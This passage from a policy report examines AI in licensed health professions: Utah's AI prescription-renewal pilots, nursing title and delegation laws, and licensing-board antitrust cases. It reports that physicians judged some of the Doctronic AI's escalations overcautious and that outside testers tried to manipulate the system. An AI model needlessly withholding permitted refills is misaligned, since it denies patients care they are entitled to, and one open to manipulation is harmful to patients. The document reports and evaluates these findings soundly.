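In May, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They agreed with 69 percent of the escalations and considered the others overcautious.

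The AI and the physician agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests. The AI was more cautious than the physician in about nine and less cautious in about six. Those six matter most for safety, because without a physician the patients would have received their drugs with no further questions.

A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97 percent of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one of the two physicians. In *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, Utah officials concluded that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

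The second reviews can't support that conclusion on their own. Fierce Healthcare describes them only for renewals that the first physician had held back, so they could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. To learn how often physicians disagree, Doctronic would also need second opinions on a sample of the renewals that the first physician approved. The state's guidance, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, asks companies to report a measured rate of disagreement between humans for comparison.

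Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the sample was small. They judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician would probably not have known about it either and would have agreed with the AI. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address the reviewers' ties to the company, but it will reveal symptoms the AI missed only if someone talks to patients or checks their full records.

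The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company rated none of its disagreement cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

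Some harms would take longer to appear, and a patient whose kidneys slowly worsen may not connect this with a refill. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. (This is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, estimated by dividing three by the number of cases.) At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors.

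The office also lacked robust evidence of benefits. In its memo, it cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. But people also skip doses because of cost or side effects, and quicker renewals would solve neither problem. The pilot would have to show that Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

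Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect test for deciding when to stop requiring their approval. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends three renewals in every 100. A careful physician who catches all three would agree with it 97 percent of the time, while a careless one who approves everything would agree 100 percent of the time. Legion Health, which runs a Utah pilot for psychiatric refills, needs more than 98 percent agreement in its first 250 requests to move past the first stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI in this example would advance only if the careless physician reviewed it. Adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, and counting how many the physicians catch, would help show whether high agreement reflects a good AI or an inattentive reviewer.

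### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went from letting AI renew physicians' prescriptions to letting it issue initial ones. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved Nolla Health's AI to prescribe for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose among treatments the company has prepared in advance, much as Smartlaw, the German contract generator, uses prewritten passages. But choosing the treatment that fits a particular patient is still diagnosis, which a doctor would normally have to do.

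The state has kept the stakes low. Nolla's AI may prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, but not pills, and it must refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A mistake is therefore much less likely to cause lasting injury than a mistake with a blood thinner. The pilots withdraw the physician in similar steps:

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Last stage |
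|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | 250 patients, later changed to 250 renewals per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10 percent of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | 250 requests, with over 98 percent agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99 percent agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels | 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Weekly sample |

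Nolla's figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). According to the state's published answers, the first stage is stricter. Two independent physicians approve each prescription, and the pilot needs at least 95 percent agreement to advance. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, so the system would probably pass unless it missed a case it should have refused.

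Utah also approved August AI for routine refills and Expect Fitness for software that designs pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had started by 8 October. About 40 more proposals were waiting when officials gave their presentation to the medical board. A state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether Nolla's product also needs federal approval as a medical device.

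### What doctors' organisations have asked for

The Utah pilot worried physicians elsewhere. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch submitted her resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. She asked the association to write model legislation that would declare that AI will not be "a prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician" and stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI. She cited Doctronic, as well as a federal bill on AI prescribing and a model bill for autonomous AI providers from the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas.

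The policies the AMA announced after its annual meeting in June were narrower and included neither of Tyroch's proposed laws. According to the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, delegates opposed letting autonomous AI replace physicians in insurers' coverage decisions. They also called for standards that let physicians see and evaluate the evidence behind an AI's clinical advice. An insurer's AI that refuses treatment is easier to oppose because it threatens both patients and physicians, whereas an AI that renews a prescription for $4 may suit the patient well.

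In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, a month after publishing a framework for authorising particular AI functions. The two are compatible because a licence would cover everything a physician may do, while an authorisation could cover a single task such as renewing a statin. Even the AMA's older policy calls for a physician's involvement "with few exceptions" rather than always, and it says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures. The association has therefore left some room for AI to act without a physician's approval, although Tyroch's first proposal would have removed most of it.

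The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, addressed Doctronic directly in a letter to Utah's medical board on 25 June. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It argued that agreement rates alone don't prove safety, and wanted studies of whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly refuses refills. Those tests are reasonable, and an AI could pass them. But the College would also require "appropriate physician oversight". If that means a physician must approve every renewal, it would rule out autonomous renewals regardless of the evidence.

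The College also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This is a real concern, but it is at least as much an argument against relying on sign-off, because a physician who trusts the computer too much may approve its recommendation without properly checking it. The patient would then wrongly believe that a physician had checked it, whereas in the last stage of Utah's pilot, everyone knows that no physician has checked most of the renewals.

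The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) recognised this problem while supporting the board's call for a suspension. In a letter of 13 May, it warned that supervision could become "little more than rubber-stamp approval" and asked boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject an AI's output. Such records would at least reveal a physician who never disagrees with the AI. Planted errors would still be useful, because the records wouldn't show whether the AI had made any mistakes for the physician to catch.

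Public Citizen earns nothing from office visits, so its support suggests that the board's objections were about more than physicians' income. Physicians and Doctronic both have financial interests, though. A refill request can lead to a paid appointment, which gives physicians a reason to keep control of refills. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, himself a physician, hopes to automate enough routine work for doctors to manage thousands more patients than they do today. If the law still required doctors to approve every decision, they would have to review each one very quickly.

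### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

A general chatbot has no physician to approve its answers. Private plaintiffs have alleged that ChatGPT practised medicine, including in an October 2026 case over an epilepsy death. Doctronic's AI, in the Utah pilot, can send a pharmacy an order for a drug, whereas ChatGPT can only give advice. A plaintiff therefore has to persuade a court that such advice amounts to diagnosing or treating a patient.

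If the court agrees, the missing licence can make negligence easier to prove. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no medical licence. New York's highest court held that the jury could not infer negligence from the missing licence and that she had to prove the treatment itself was unskilful. The legislature later changed the rule, so if practising medicine without authorisation causes an injury or death, the lack of authorisation now counts as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant has to rebut.

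The plaintiff still has to prove that the advice caused the harm. This may be difficult in an epilepsy case, because seizures can kill even people who follow their doctors' instructions. But a court may find it easier to apply a licensing law here because the claim, unlike Nippon's, comes from the patient's side.

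## Nursing: titles, delegation and the right to overrule software

Most registered nurses are employees, so they rarely choose the software they work with. The hospital buys it and saves money if it replaces part of a nurse's work. Bonnie Castillo, who then led the union National Nurses United, told the Senate that hospital employers had used such technologies to try to "outsource, devalue, deskill, and automate our work". Physicians have mostly used licensing rules against outsiders, while nurses are also using them, along with union contracts and legal limits on patients per nurse, against their own employers.

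### Who may be called a nurse

Nurses in Oregon grew anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work that nurses did at ten times that rate, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Travis Nelson, a nurse and Democratic state representative, responded with House Bill 2748. Nelson argued in *Nurse Title Protections* that Oregon protected the title "nurse" from misuse by individuals but not by technology. The governor signed the bill in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

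As introduced, the bill barred any "nonhuman entity" from using "nurse" or similar titles. The amended version (Oregon Legislature, 2025) instead lists the prohibited titles and abbreviations. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 names eight titles, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant, but not "nurse" by itself. A company might therefore argue that it can still sell an "AI nurse", although the bill's plain-language summary says a nonhuman may not call itself "a nurse or similar title".

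The law does not restrict what the software does, so it does not stop a hospital from using an AI "care assistant" to phone patients after surgery and ask about their wounds. The law protects patients who would trust the caller more if they thought it was a nurse, but it does little for a nurse whose calls the software has taken over.

Washington followed in 2026. Supporters of its bill cited Oregon's law and argued for worker protection alongside patient safety and transparency, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*. Nodell (2026), in *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse*, a column for the state nurses' association, writes that only licensed humans may now use nursing titles, including plain "nurse", or provide nursing services. Delaware's House Bill 191 also covers physicians. Its January 2026 text (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) lists "Nurse" and "Doctor"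 among the forbidden titles and bars the state from certifying an AI to practise medicine. The tracker PRIA, in *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code*, records the bill as signed.

### What a nurse may hand over

Nurses have long handed some of their work to aides. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association issued joint guidelines on this in 2019. A nurse may delegate a task if it suits the patient's condition, the aide has the right training, and the nurse gives clear directions and supervises. A nurse may not delegate nursing judgement. An aide can take a patient's blood pressure, for example, but the nurse has to decide whether the reading means the patient is getting worse.

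California put much of this into a statute in 1999. Hospitals there may not have unlicensed staff assess a patient's condition or teach patients how to care for themselves after discharge, even under a nurse's supervision. But the statute was written with human staff in mind, and it was unclear whether software counted as unlicensed staff.

AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, deals with software directly. The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored it. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Without the ban on directing unlicensed staff, an aide could examine a patient by following instructions on a tablet, and the hospital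 could say that the aide had made no judgements.

No licensing board has applied the law yet, because it should take effect in January 2027. Its probable effect varies with the task:

- **Triage calls.** Software may collect a caller's symptoms for a nurse. If it tells a man with chest tightness that he can wait until Monday, it has assessed him. California already draws this line for health plans' telephone advice lines, where unlicensed staff may ask questions but may not use the answers to decide whether the caller needs to be seen.
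- **Monitoring.** A program that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis and alerts the nurse leaves the assessment to her. A program that decides on its own to stop the overnight checks probably doesn't.
- **Discharge instructions.** AI may send reminders and help patients find information, because the law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement. A patient who asks whether her swollen leg is normal needs an assessment, so the software should pass her to a nurse.

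The nurses originally wanted a broader bill, and the March version would have banned AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). That might have ended the use of sepsis alerts, which inform a nurse's judgement without replacing it. In August the Medical Board of California still listed more than 30 opponents of a version amended in July, including Kaiser Permanente, the records company Epic and many chambers of commerce. The California Hospital Association became neutral after amendments, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*.

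The compromise depends heavily on the word "independently", which the law doesn't define. A hospital could have one nurse approve a hundred AI triage decisions an hour and argue that the AI never acted independently. Physicians' sign-off has the same weakness, except that a nurse's employer also controls how fast she works.

New Mexico's HB 178 calls for rules on AI in nursing, according to LexisNexis' *State legislatures continue to tackle AI use in healthcare*. The details can therefore change without a new statute. An Illinois bill would completely prohibit substituting AI for nursing services. The bill went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*.

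### The right to overrule the software

A nurse with the formal right to overrule software may still be afraid to do so. Assemblymember Liz Ortega told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in a "double bind", because they are blamed if they follow a wrong recommendation and risk retaliation if they override it. Her bill, AB 2575, was the nurses' attempt to fix this.

Under the final wording in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), an employer could not retaliate against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" the software's output. Workers would still have to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's written policies, except a policy of always deferring to the software. A worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

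The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* objected that the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill's effect. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for negligent care, as long as overriding the software wasn't the only reason. The bill's use of "solely" would have been a problem for nurses, since a hospital can usually find a second reason to discipline them.

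Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill expressly said the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But if a hospital said it had fired a nurse for a dangerous decision, the commissioner would have had to judge whether that was the real reason, which is hard without some opinion on whether the decision was dangerous. A nursing board would know more about the care but has little experience with employment disputes.

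The vetoed bill would also have barred a developer or hospital from arguing in a lawsuit that a nurse's failure to override the software broke the chain of causation and ended its liability. It could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame. This provision did not involve the Labor Commissioner, and Nonalgorithmic notes that the veto message did not discuss it.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would go further. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in October 2025, and it went to committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Employers would have to let professionals override an AI output when they judge that doing so is "appropriate for the patient". They would also need a committee on clinical AI with at least as many non-managers as managers and a seat for any union. An employer that punished a nurse for a permitted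 override could face a penalty of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations, and the nurse could also sue.

The bill would also forbid employers to share data on how often a particular professional overrides the software. This would stop managers from ranking nurses by how often they follow it. But Public Citizen wanted boards to require override records to help them find professionals who approve the software's output without checking it, and the ban would make that harder. The bill does allow the data to be used in malpractice cases and lets employers review how the software performs.

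Unions can seek similar protection by contract. When thousands of New York City nurses went on strike in January 2026, their demands included limits on AI. Many union contracts already require "just cause" for discipline, so a nurse punished for overriding software can ask an arbitrator to decide whether she had a good reason. A clause explicitly allowing overrides would mean she doesn't also have to prove that she was allowed to depart from the software. Nurses without a union have neither the just-cause requirement nor an override clause to rely on.

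There is good evidence that nurses sometimes need to overrule software. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's widely used sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. A nurse who treated every alert as an order would have wasted a lot of time. Epic has since revised the model.

Ignoring good software is dangerous too. At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, a program flagged patients likely to deteriorate, and nurses working remotely checked each alert before contacting the ward. Escobar and colleagues (2020), some of them Kaiser researchers, found that flagged patients were about 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients before Kaiser introduced the system. A right to overrule software doesn't help when a clinician wrongly agrees with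 it. In a 2023 study cited in the Medical Board of California's analysis, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they used a deliberately biased model.

### The nine-dollar nurse

The $9 program came from Hippocratic AI, a California company whose agents phone patients about matters such as medication and recovery from surgery. The comparison with a $90 nurse overstates the savings, since the median American registered nurse earned about $45 an hour in 2024. Phone calls are also only part of a nurse's job. But $9 is still a fifth of the median wage, which gives a hospital that makes thousands of follow-up calls a strong reason to automate them. Automation may also let the hospital make calls that no nurse had time for.

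The safety evidence is large but comes from the company itself. Bhimani and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,000 clinicians, mostly nurses, pose as patients in about 307,000 test calls. They rated 99.4 percent of the latest version's advice as correct and found no advice likely to cause severe harm. At that rate, a million calls would include about 6,000 with wrong advice. A nurse playing a patient also knows which symptoms matter, whereas a confused 80-year-old may not mention them. An independent trial could assign real patients to calls from a nurse, an AI or nobody, then compare how many return to hospital.

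AI vendors say they are filling a nursing shortage. In a 2024 survey by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and its partners, about 40 percent of nurses said they intended to leave or retire within five years. The sample was national, but intentions are a poor forecast, and nurses who blame their workload may stay if staffing improves. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, worries in AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* that AI will give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing".

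### Staffing and deaths

Nurses' best evidence is on staffing. Aiken and colleagues (2002) surveyed more than 10,000 nurses in Pennsylvania and linked their workloads to the records of about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of death within 30 days. About 2 percent of the patients died, so if the link is causal, one more patient per nurse means roughly 14 more deaths per 10,000 surgical patients.

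Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, and the study could adjust for only some of those differences. Needleman and colleagues (2011) avoided much of this problem by comparing shifts within a single hospital. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2 percent for each shift the patient spent on a unit staffed well below its target.

Studies of legally required nurse-to-patient ratios have more mixed results. Queensland, in Australia, set minimum ratios in 2016. McHugh and colleagues (2021) found that the odds of death then fell by 11 percent in the 27 hospitals covered but did not fall in 28 others. California has required at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards since 2005. Cook and colleagues (2012) found that this law increased staffing but did not improve the two patient outcomes they studied, bedsores and deaths from treatable complications. So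 short staffing very probably causes deaths, but whether a fixed ratio prevents them depends on how short-staffed the hospitals were beforehand.

These studies all measure how many patients each nurse has, which is what a ratio controls. None examines what patients call the software. A hospital could obey Oregon's law and still increase from five patients per nurse to six because an AI now watches the monitors. California's ratio would prevent this, since only licensed nurses count towards it.

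Software can still affect staffing above the minimum. California hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker, and some now let an algorithm score how sick they are. In 2024, the union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and union members. Of those whose hospitals used such systems, 69 percent said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The union's survey probably attracted nurses with complaints, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right. But if the algorithm scores patients too low, the ward gets too few nurses, and a nurse can't fix that by overriding one recommendation at the bedside.

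The staffing studies come from hospitals where nurses did nearly all the monitoring of patients and recording themselves, so they don't prove that today's ratios will always be right. If AI took over the paperwork, a nurse might care for six patients as safely as she now cares for five. A hospital that believes this should have to test it on patient outcomes before it cuts staff. AFT reports that nurses also fear a Cicero Institute model bill on licensing AI, because hospitals might use its ban on protectionist rules against staffing requirements.

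### An argument nurses have heard before

For decades, physicians' organisations have opposed letting nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision, saying that patients would be less safe. Nurse practitioners answered with studies of their patients' outcomes. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing sided with them, and the model rules it helped write in 2008 would license them as independent practitioners. Nurses' organisations are now defending a boundary themselves. Byrd calls nursing "fundamentally a human profession" and says technology cannot replicate its judgement and compassion.

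The two positions are compatible up to a point. A board can revoke a nurse practitioner's licence, whereas an AI has no licence, and the bedside nurses behind the California bills have different interests from nurse practitioners. But the nurse practitioners' best argument was that outcomes should decide who may do a task, even if the profession that used to do it objects. If an AI follow-up call kept as many patients out of hospital as a nurse's call did, and the company accepted liability for the AI's mistakes, nurses would find it hard to reject that argument for that task.

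## Licensing boards: who sits on them, who complains and what competition law allows

In most professions, a licensing board decides whether to act against someone who does reserved work without a licence, and most of the board's members do that work for a living. A board made up mostly of dentists may therefore have to judge whether a cheaper competitor is legal. Federal competition law limits what such a board can do, but it mostly does not restrict state legislatures or state supreme courts.

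### From complaint to court

A case usually begins with a complaint. When Rhode and Ricca surveyed the officials who enforce UPL rules, only 38 percent of jurisdictions said they would investigate without one. An investigation can be simple. Pennsylvania's investigator only had to open an account and talk to Emilie. But boards have few investigators, partly because their salaries come from licence fees, which the practitioners on a board like to keep low, as the law professor Rebecca Allensworth explained on Freakonomics Radio.

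If a board thinks it has found a violation, it normally sends a cease-and-desist letter, which tells the recipient to stop and threatens legal action. The letter often has no legal force of its own. North Carolina's dental board, for example, has broad authority over dentists. But the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that the board can only ask a court for an injunction against anyone else, as any resident of the state can.

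Most cases end with the letter. In Rhode and Ricca's survey, 45 percent of respondents said they settled most or nearly all of their cases informally, and 88 percent had ten or fewer court proceedings a year. Judges therefore seldom check whether the officials have read the law correctly. A small start-up may stop selling a lawful product because it can't afford a lawsuit, which OpenAI can easily pay for.

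If the recipient continues, the board can seek an injunction, and anyone who disobeys the injunction is in contempt of court. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and they have more urgent work. A lawyer for New York's bar told Rhode and Ricca that without real harm, unlicensed practice is "never going to be a high priority" for prosecutors. Nine jurisdictions reported that their enforcement of UPL rules was inactive or nonexistent.

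### Who fills the seats

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, checked the membership rules of all 1,790 state licensing boards she could identify. The law requires 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, to have a majority of practising licence holders. The real share is probably higher, because she left out bar associations, on the grounds that statutes did not create them, and found boards where the public's seats were empty or their occupants had no vote. In North Carolina, dentists elect six of the dental board's eight members, hygienists elect a seventh, and the governor appoints the eighth, a consumer. The law gives no public official a way to remove the elected members.

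Practitioners can tell good dentistry from bad, which is a strong reason to have them on a board. ARPL (2025), a coalition of professional organisations, reports that more than 67 percent of Americans think a licensing system overseen by a professional board offers the best protection, though few respondents are likely to have seen a board at work.

Allensworth spent four years attending board meetings in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), and interviewed more than 180 people from 28 professions. At her first meeting, the board considered a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. It gave him back his licence, and spent most of the hearing on how to make him use a chaperone without alerting his patients. Boards were tougher on people working without a licence. The board for alarm installers was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work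 than on one about quality or safety.

That ratio probably overstates the bias, because unlicensed work is easier to prove than bad work, which may require an expert and a hearing. The book also covers only one state, so it is better evidence of how boards go wrong than of how often they do. But it explains the leniency persuasively. Allensworth found no personal ties between the doctor and the board, and she thinks the board's physicians saw someone who had started out like them and lost his way, which is a sympathy an AI company can't expect.

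Allensworth would give more power to full-time state employees, who in her experience often knew better than the board members they served. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, doubts that boards should have any enforcement power.

### Who complains about unlicensed legal work

Rhode and Ricca's survey is still the main source on complaints about the unauthorized practice of law. In the summer of 2013 they emailed and telephoned the officials responsible for enforcement, and got answers from 47 bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Of the 31 that could say where their complaints came from, 74 percent received half or fewer from clients or consumers, and 42 percent received at least half from lawyers.

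Lawyers might still be reporting real harm that the clients had not noticed. However, 69 percent of the officials could not recall a single serious injury in the past year, though 84 percent considered unauthorized practice a threat to the public. Nearly all of those who could recall one described immigration fraud, typically a migrant who had paid a large sum and received nothing. An ethics lawyer at Virginia's bar, which considered LegalZoom's service unlawful, admitted that for routine documents the bar "has not been able to prove that nonlawyers are causing any harm".

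Rhode and Ricca read 103 court decisions about nonlawyers from the previous ten years. Courts analysed whether the work had caused or could cause harm in only a quarter of the cases, and considered whether it met a public need in 11 percent. Only 3 percent of the cases concerned immigration, although nearly all the injuries that officials remembered involved immigration.

The situation had improved somewhat since Rhode's earlier survey, which covered 1979. In that survey, only 2 percent of 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints came from customers and involved a specific injury. By 2013, 71 percent of the officials said that at least a quarter of their complaints came from customers.

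These figures probably miss some harm. Many answers were estimates from memory, and an undocumented migrant who has lost money to a fraud has good reason not to contact the authorities. A badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the person who made it has died. *Unauthorized Practice* (Engstrom and Knowlton, 2026) describes a British study in which experts checked 101 wills instead of waiting for complaints. A quarter were below standard, but solicitors' wills failed as often as those by other providers.

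Complaint data don't show how professionals' error rates compare with those of their substitutes. In the 1990s, Virginia's bar wanted to reserve property closings for lawyers, and the legislature asked it how often lawyers and nonlawyers made mistakes. The bar seems to have found 31 examples of harm by nonlawyers. Federal competition officials replied that these came from tens of thousands of closings over 15 years, and the legislature let nonlawyers continue. Similarly, 31 bad answers from an AI could be alarming or trivial, depending on how many people asked it for advice and what a lawyer would have told them.

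### Dentists against teeth whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina started whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 nondentists were doing it for less, some at kiosks in shopping malls, and dentists complained to the state's dental board. Most were mainly concerned about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers.

North Carolina's dental board put a dentist in charge of its inquiry into teeth whitening by non-dentists, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took part. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in that period earned substantial fees from whitening. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to whitening businesses and manufacturers, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also suggested that malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering whitening in the state.

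The state's dental law did not mention whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, but a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve it. Instead, the board extended the definition of dentistry by letter. The Institute for Justice's *The Power of Licensing Boards* calls such expansion "license creep". Boards could easily be tempted to do the same with AI, because most licensing laws are older than the software.

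In 2010 the FTC charged the board with excluding competitors. The board said it was protecting the public, but the FTC found "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board also claimed state-action immunity. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law has not applied to a state's own decision to restrict competition, and the board argued that this immunity covered it because it was a state agency.

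The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in February 2015. If active members of a profession make up a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers, the board is immune only if the state has a clear policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, and have the power to veto or change it. An unused power is not enough, and the supervisor can't be in the same business.

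The American Dental Association (2014) and the American Medical Association had supported the board. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that a board created by the legislature was part of the state regardless of who sat on it. He also asked how many dentists amount to a controlling number, which the majority did not specify. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, had raised the concern at the hearing that a state might reasonably want brain surgeons rather than bureaucrats to decide who may operate on brains. The majority's rule allows this as long as someone without a stake reviews the surgeons' decisions.

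Even if a board loses its immunity, its opponent must still prove an unreasonable restraint of trade, which should be hard if the board has stopped something dangerous. Antitrust law also generally protects genuine lawsuits. A board that wants to stop an AI company is therefore safest if it goes to court or has a disinterested state official approve its letter to the company first.

### What states changed, and who remains immune

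The ruling led to what Allensworth calls a barrage of antitrust suits and a panic among state officials. But states mostly kept practitioners on their boards. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* compared dental boards before the ruling and ten years after it. No state had reduced the profession's share, which averaged about 85 percent, and Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had added practitioner seats. Texas had removed one practitioner and three of its five public members.

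The foundation, which sues governments over such restrictions, is wrong to conclude that almost all the boards violate the Supreme Court's standards. The Court did not forbid boards run by practitioners, but it required state supervision for them to have immunity from competition law. Several states have since added supervision. Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send certain decisions to the attorney general, Georgia gave its governor power over boards' rules, and Mississippi set up a commission of elected officials to review them. A state can also keep the final decision for itself, as Utah did when its medical board asked for a halt to Doctronic's pilot.

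The case does not affect restrictions that a legislature imposes itself. A statute is the state's own act, so it is immune from antitrust law even if the profession wrote the bill and nobody showed that it was needed. This immunity covers Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's title law. Lobbying for such laws is generally protected too.

State supreme courts have the same antitrust immunity when they make rules for lawyers. A bar association can lose its immunity when it acts alone, as Virginia's did in 1975 over minimum fees. But if the state's supreme court adopts a restriction as a rule, antitrust law no longer applies. An AI company would then need a constitutional argument or a new statute, and the court might not accept the statute.

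### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

The first important test after the dental case concerned medical consultations by phone. Teladoc, a Dallas company, charged about $40 for a call, while a visit to a doctor's office cost about $145. In April 2015 the Texas Medical Board, which reserves 12 of its 19 seats for physicians, adopted a rule barring doctors from prescribing by phone to new patients they had not first examined, either in person or by video from an approved medical site.

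The Texas Medical Board defended its rule requiring an earlier in-person visit by arguing that doctors can't safely diagnose strangers over the phone. Teladoc sued under antitrust law, and a federal judge blocked the rule in May 2015, finding the board's evidence largely anecdotal. In December he refused to dismiss the case because, although Texas courts could strike down an invalid rule, nobody in the state government was reviewing whether this one was good policy. The board dropped its appeal in 2016, and the legislature removed the requirement in 2017.

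The evidence on Teladoc's care is mixed but not alarming. Uscher-Pines and Mehrotra (2014) found that 6 percent of its California patients needed a follow-up visit for a similar problem, compared with 13 percent of patients who had gone to a doctor's office. Teladoc's patients may have had milder illnesses, though. Uscher-Pines and colleagues (2016) found that Teladoc's doctors ordered the recommended test for only 3 percent of patients with sore throats, compared with 50 percent in offices. Teladoc's doctors also prescribed unnecessary antibiotics for bronchitis more often. The board was right that care by phone falls short of some standards, but it could have required the test without banning the calls.

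In 2020, Texas's dental board similarly announced in its pandemic guidance that dentists could not practise remotely. It argued that an existing rule required them to touch the patient at every visit. The Pacific Legal Foundation sued, and the legislature then prohibited the board from banning remote dentistry.

### Online eye tests in South Carolina

Opternative, a Chicago company later renamed Visibly, sold an online vision test. Customers responded to shapes and letters on a screen, and an ophthalmologist reviewed the results and wrote a prescription for glasses. In 2016 South Carolina's legislature passed a bill banning prescriptions based only on such a test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed it on the grounds that it protected a single industry, but lawmakers overrode her.

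The dental ruling did not help Opternative because the legislature itself had passed the ban. The company challenged the ban under the state constitution. A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2021.

Optometrists feared that people who bought glasses online would skip the examination that detects glaucoma, which often has no early symptoms. The fear is reasonable, but there is little evidence on whether it came true. Wisse and colleagues (2019) found a different company's online test accurate enough for people with mild short-sightedness, but recruited only people with healthy eyes. The ban is also poorly matched to the risk, because it applies even to someone who had a full examination last month, while anyone may buy reading glasses at a pharmacy without one.

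The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a more specific objection. In 2017 it told Opternative that the test was a medical device sold without clearance, and the company recalled it in 2019. In 2022 the FDA cleared a narrower product that measures how sharply adults aged 22 to 40 can see. The company got that clearance with better evidence, but South Carolina's ban applies no matter how accurate a test is.

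### SmileDirectClub in Georgia

SmileDirectClub sold plastic teeth-straightening aligners for much less than an orthodontist charges. Staff in its shops scanned a customer's mouth, and a dentist elsewhere reviewed the scan and prescribed the aligners. In 2018 Georgia's dental board adopted a rule that allowed such scans only when a dentist was in the building, and the company sued.

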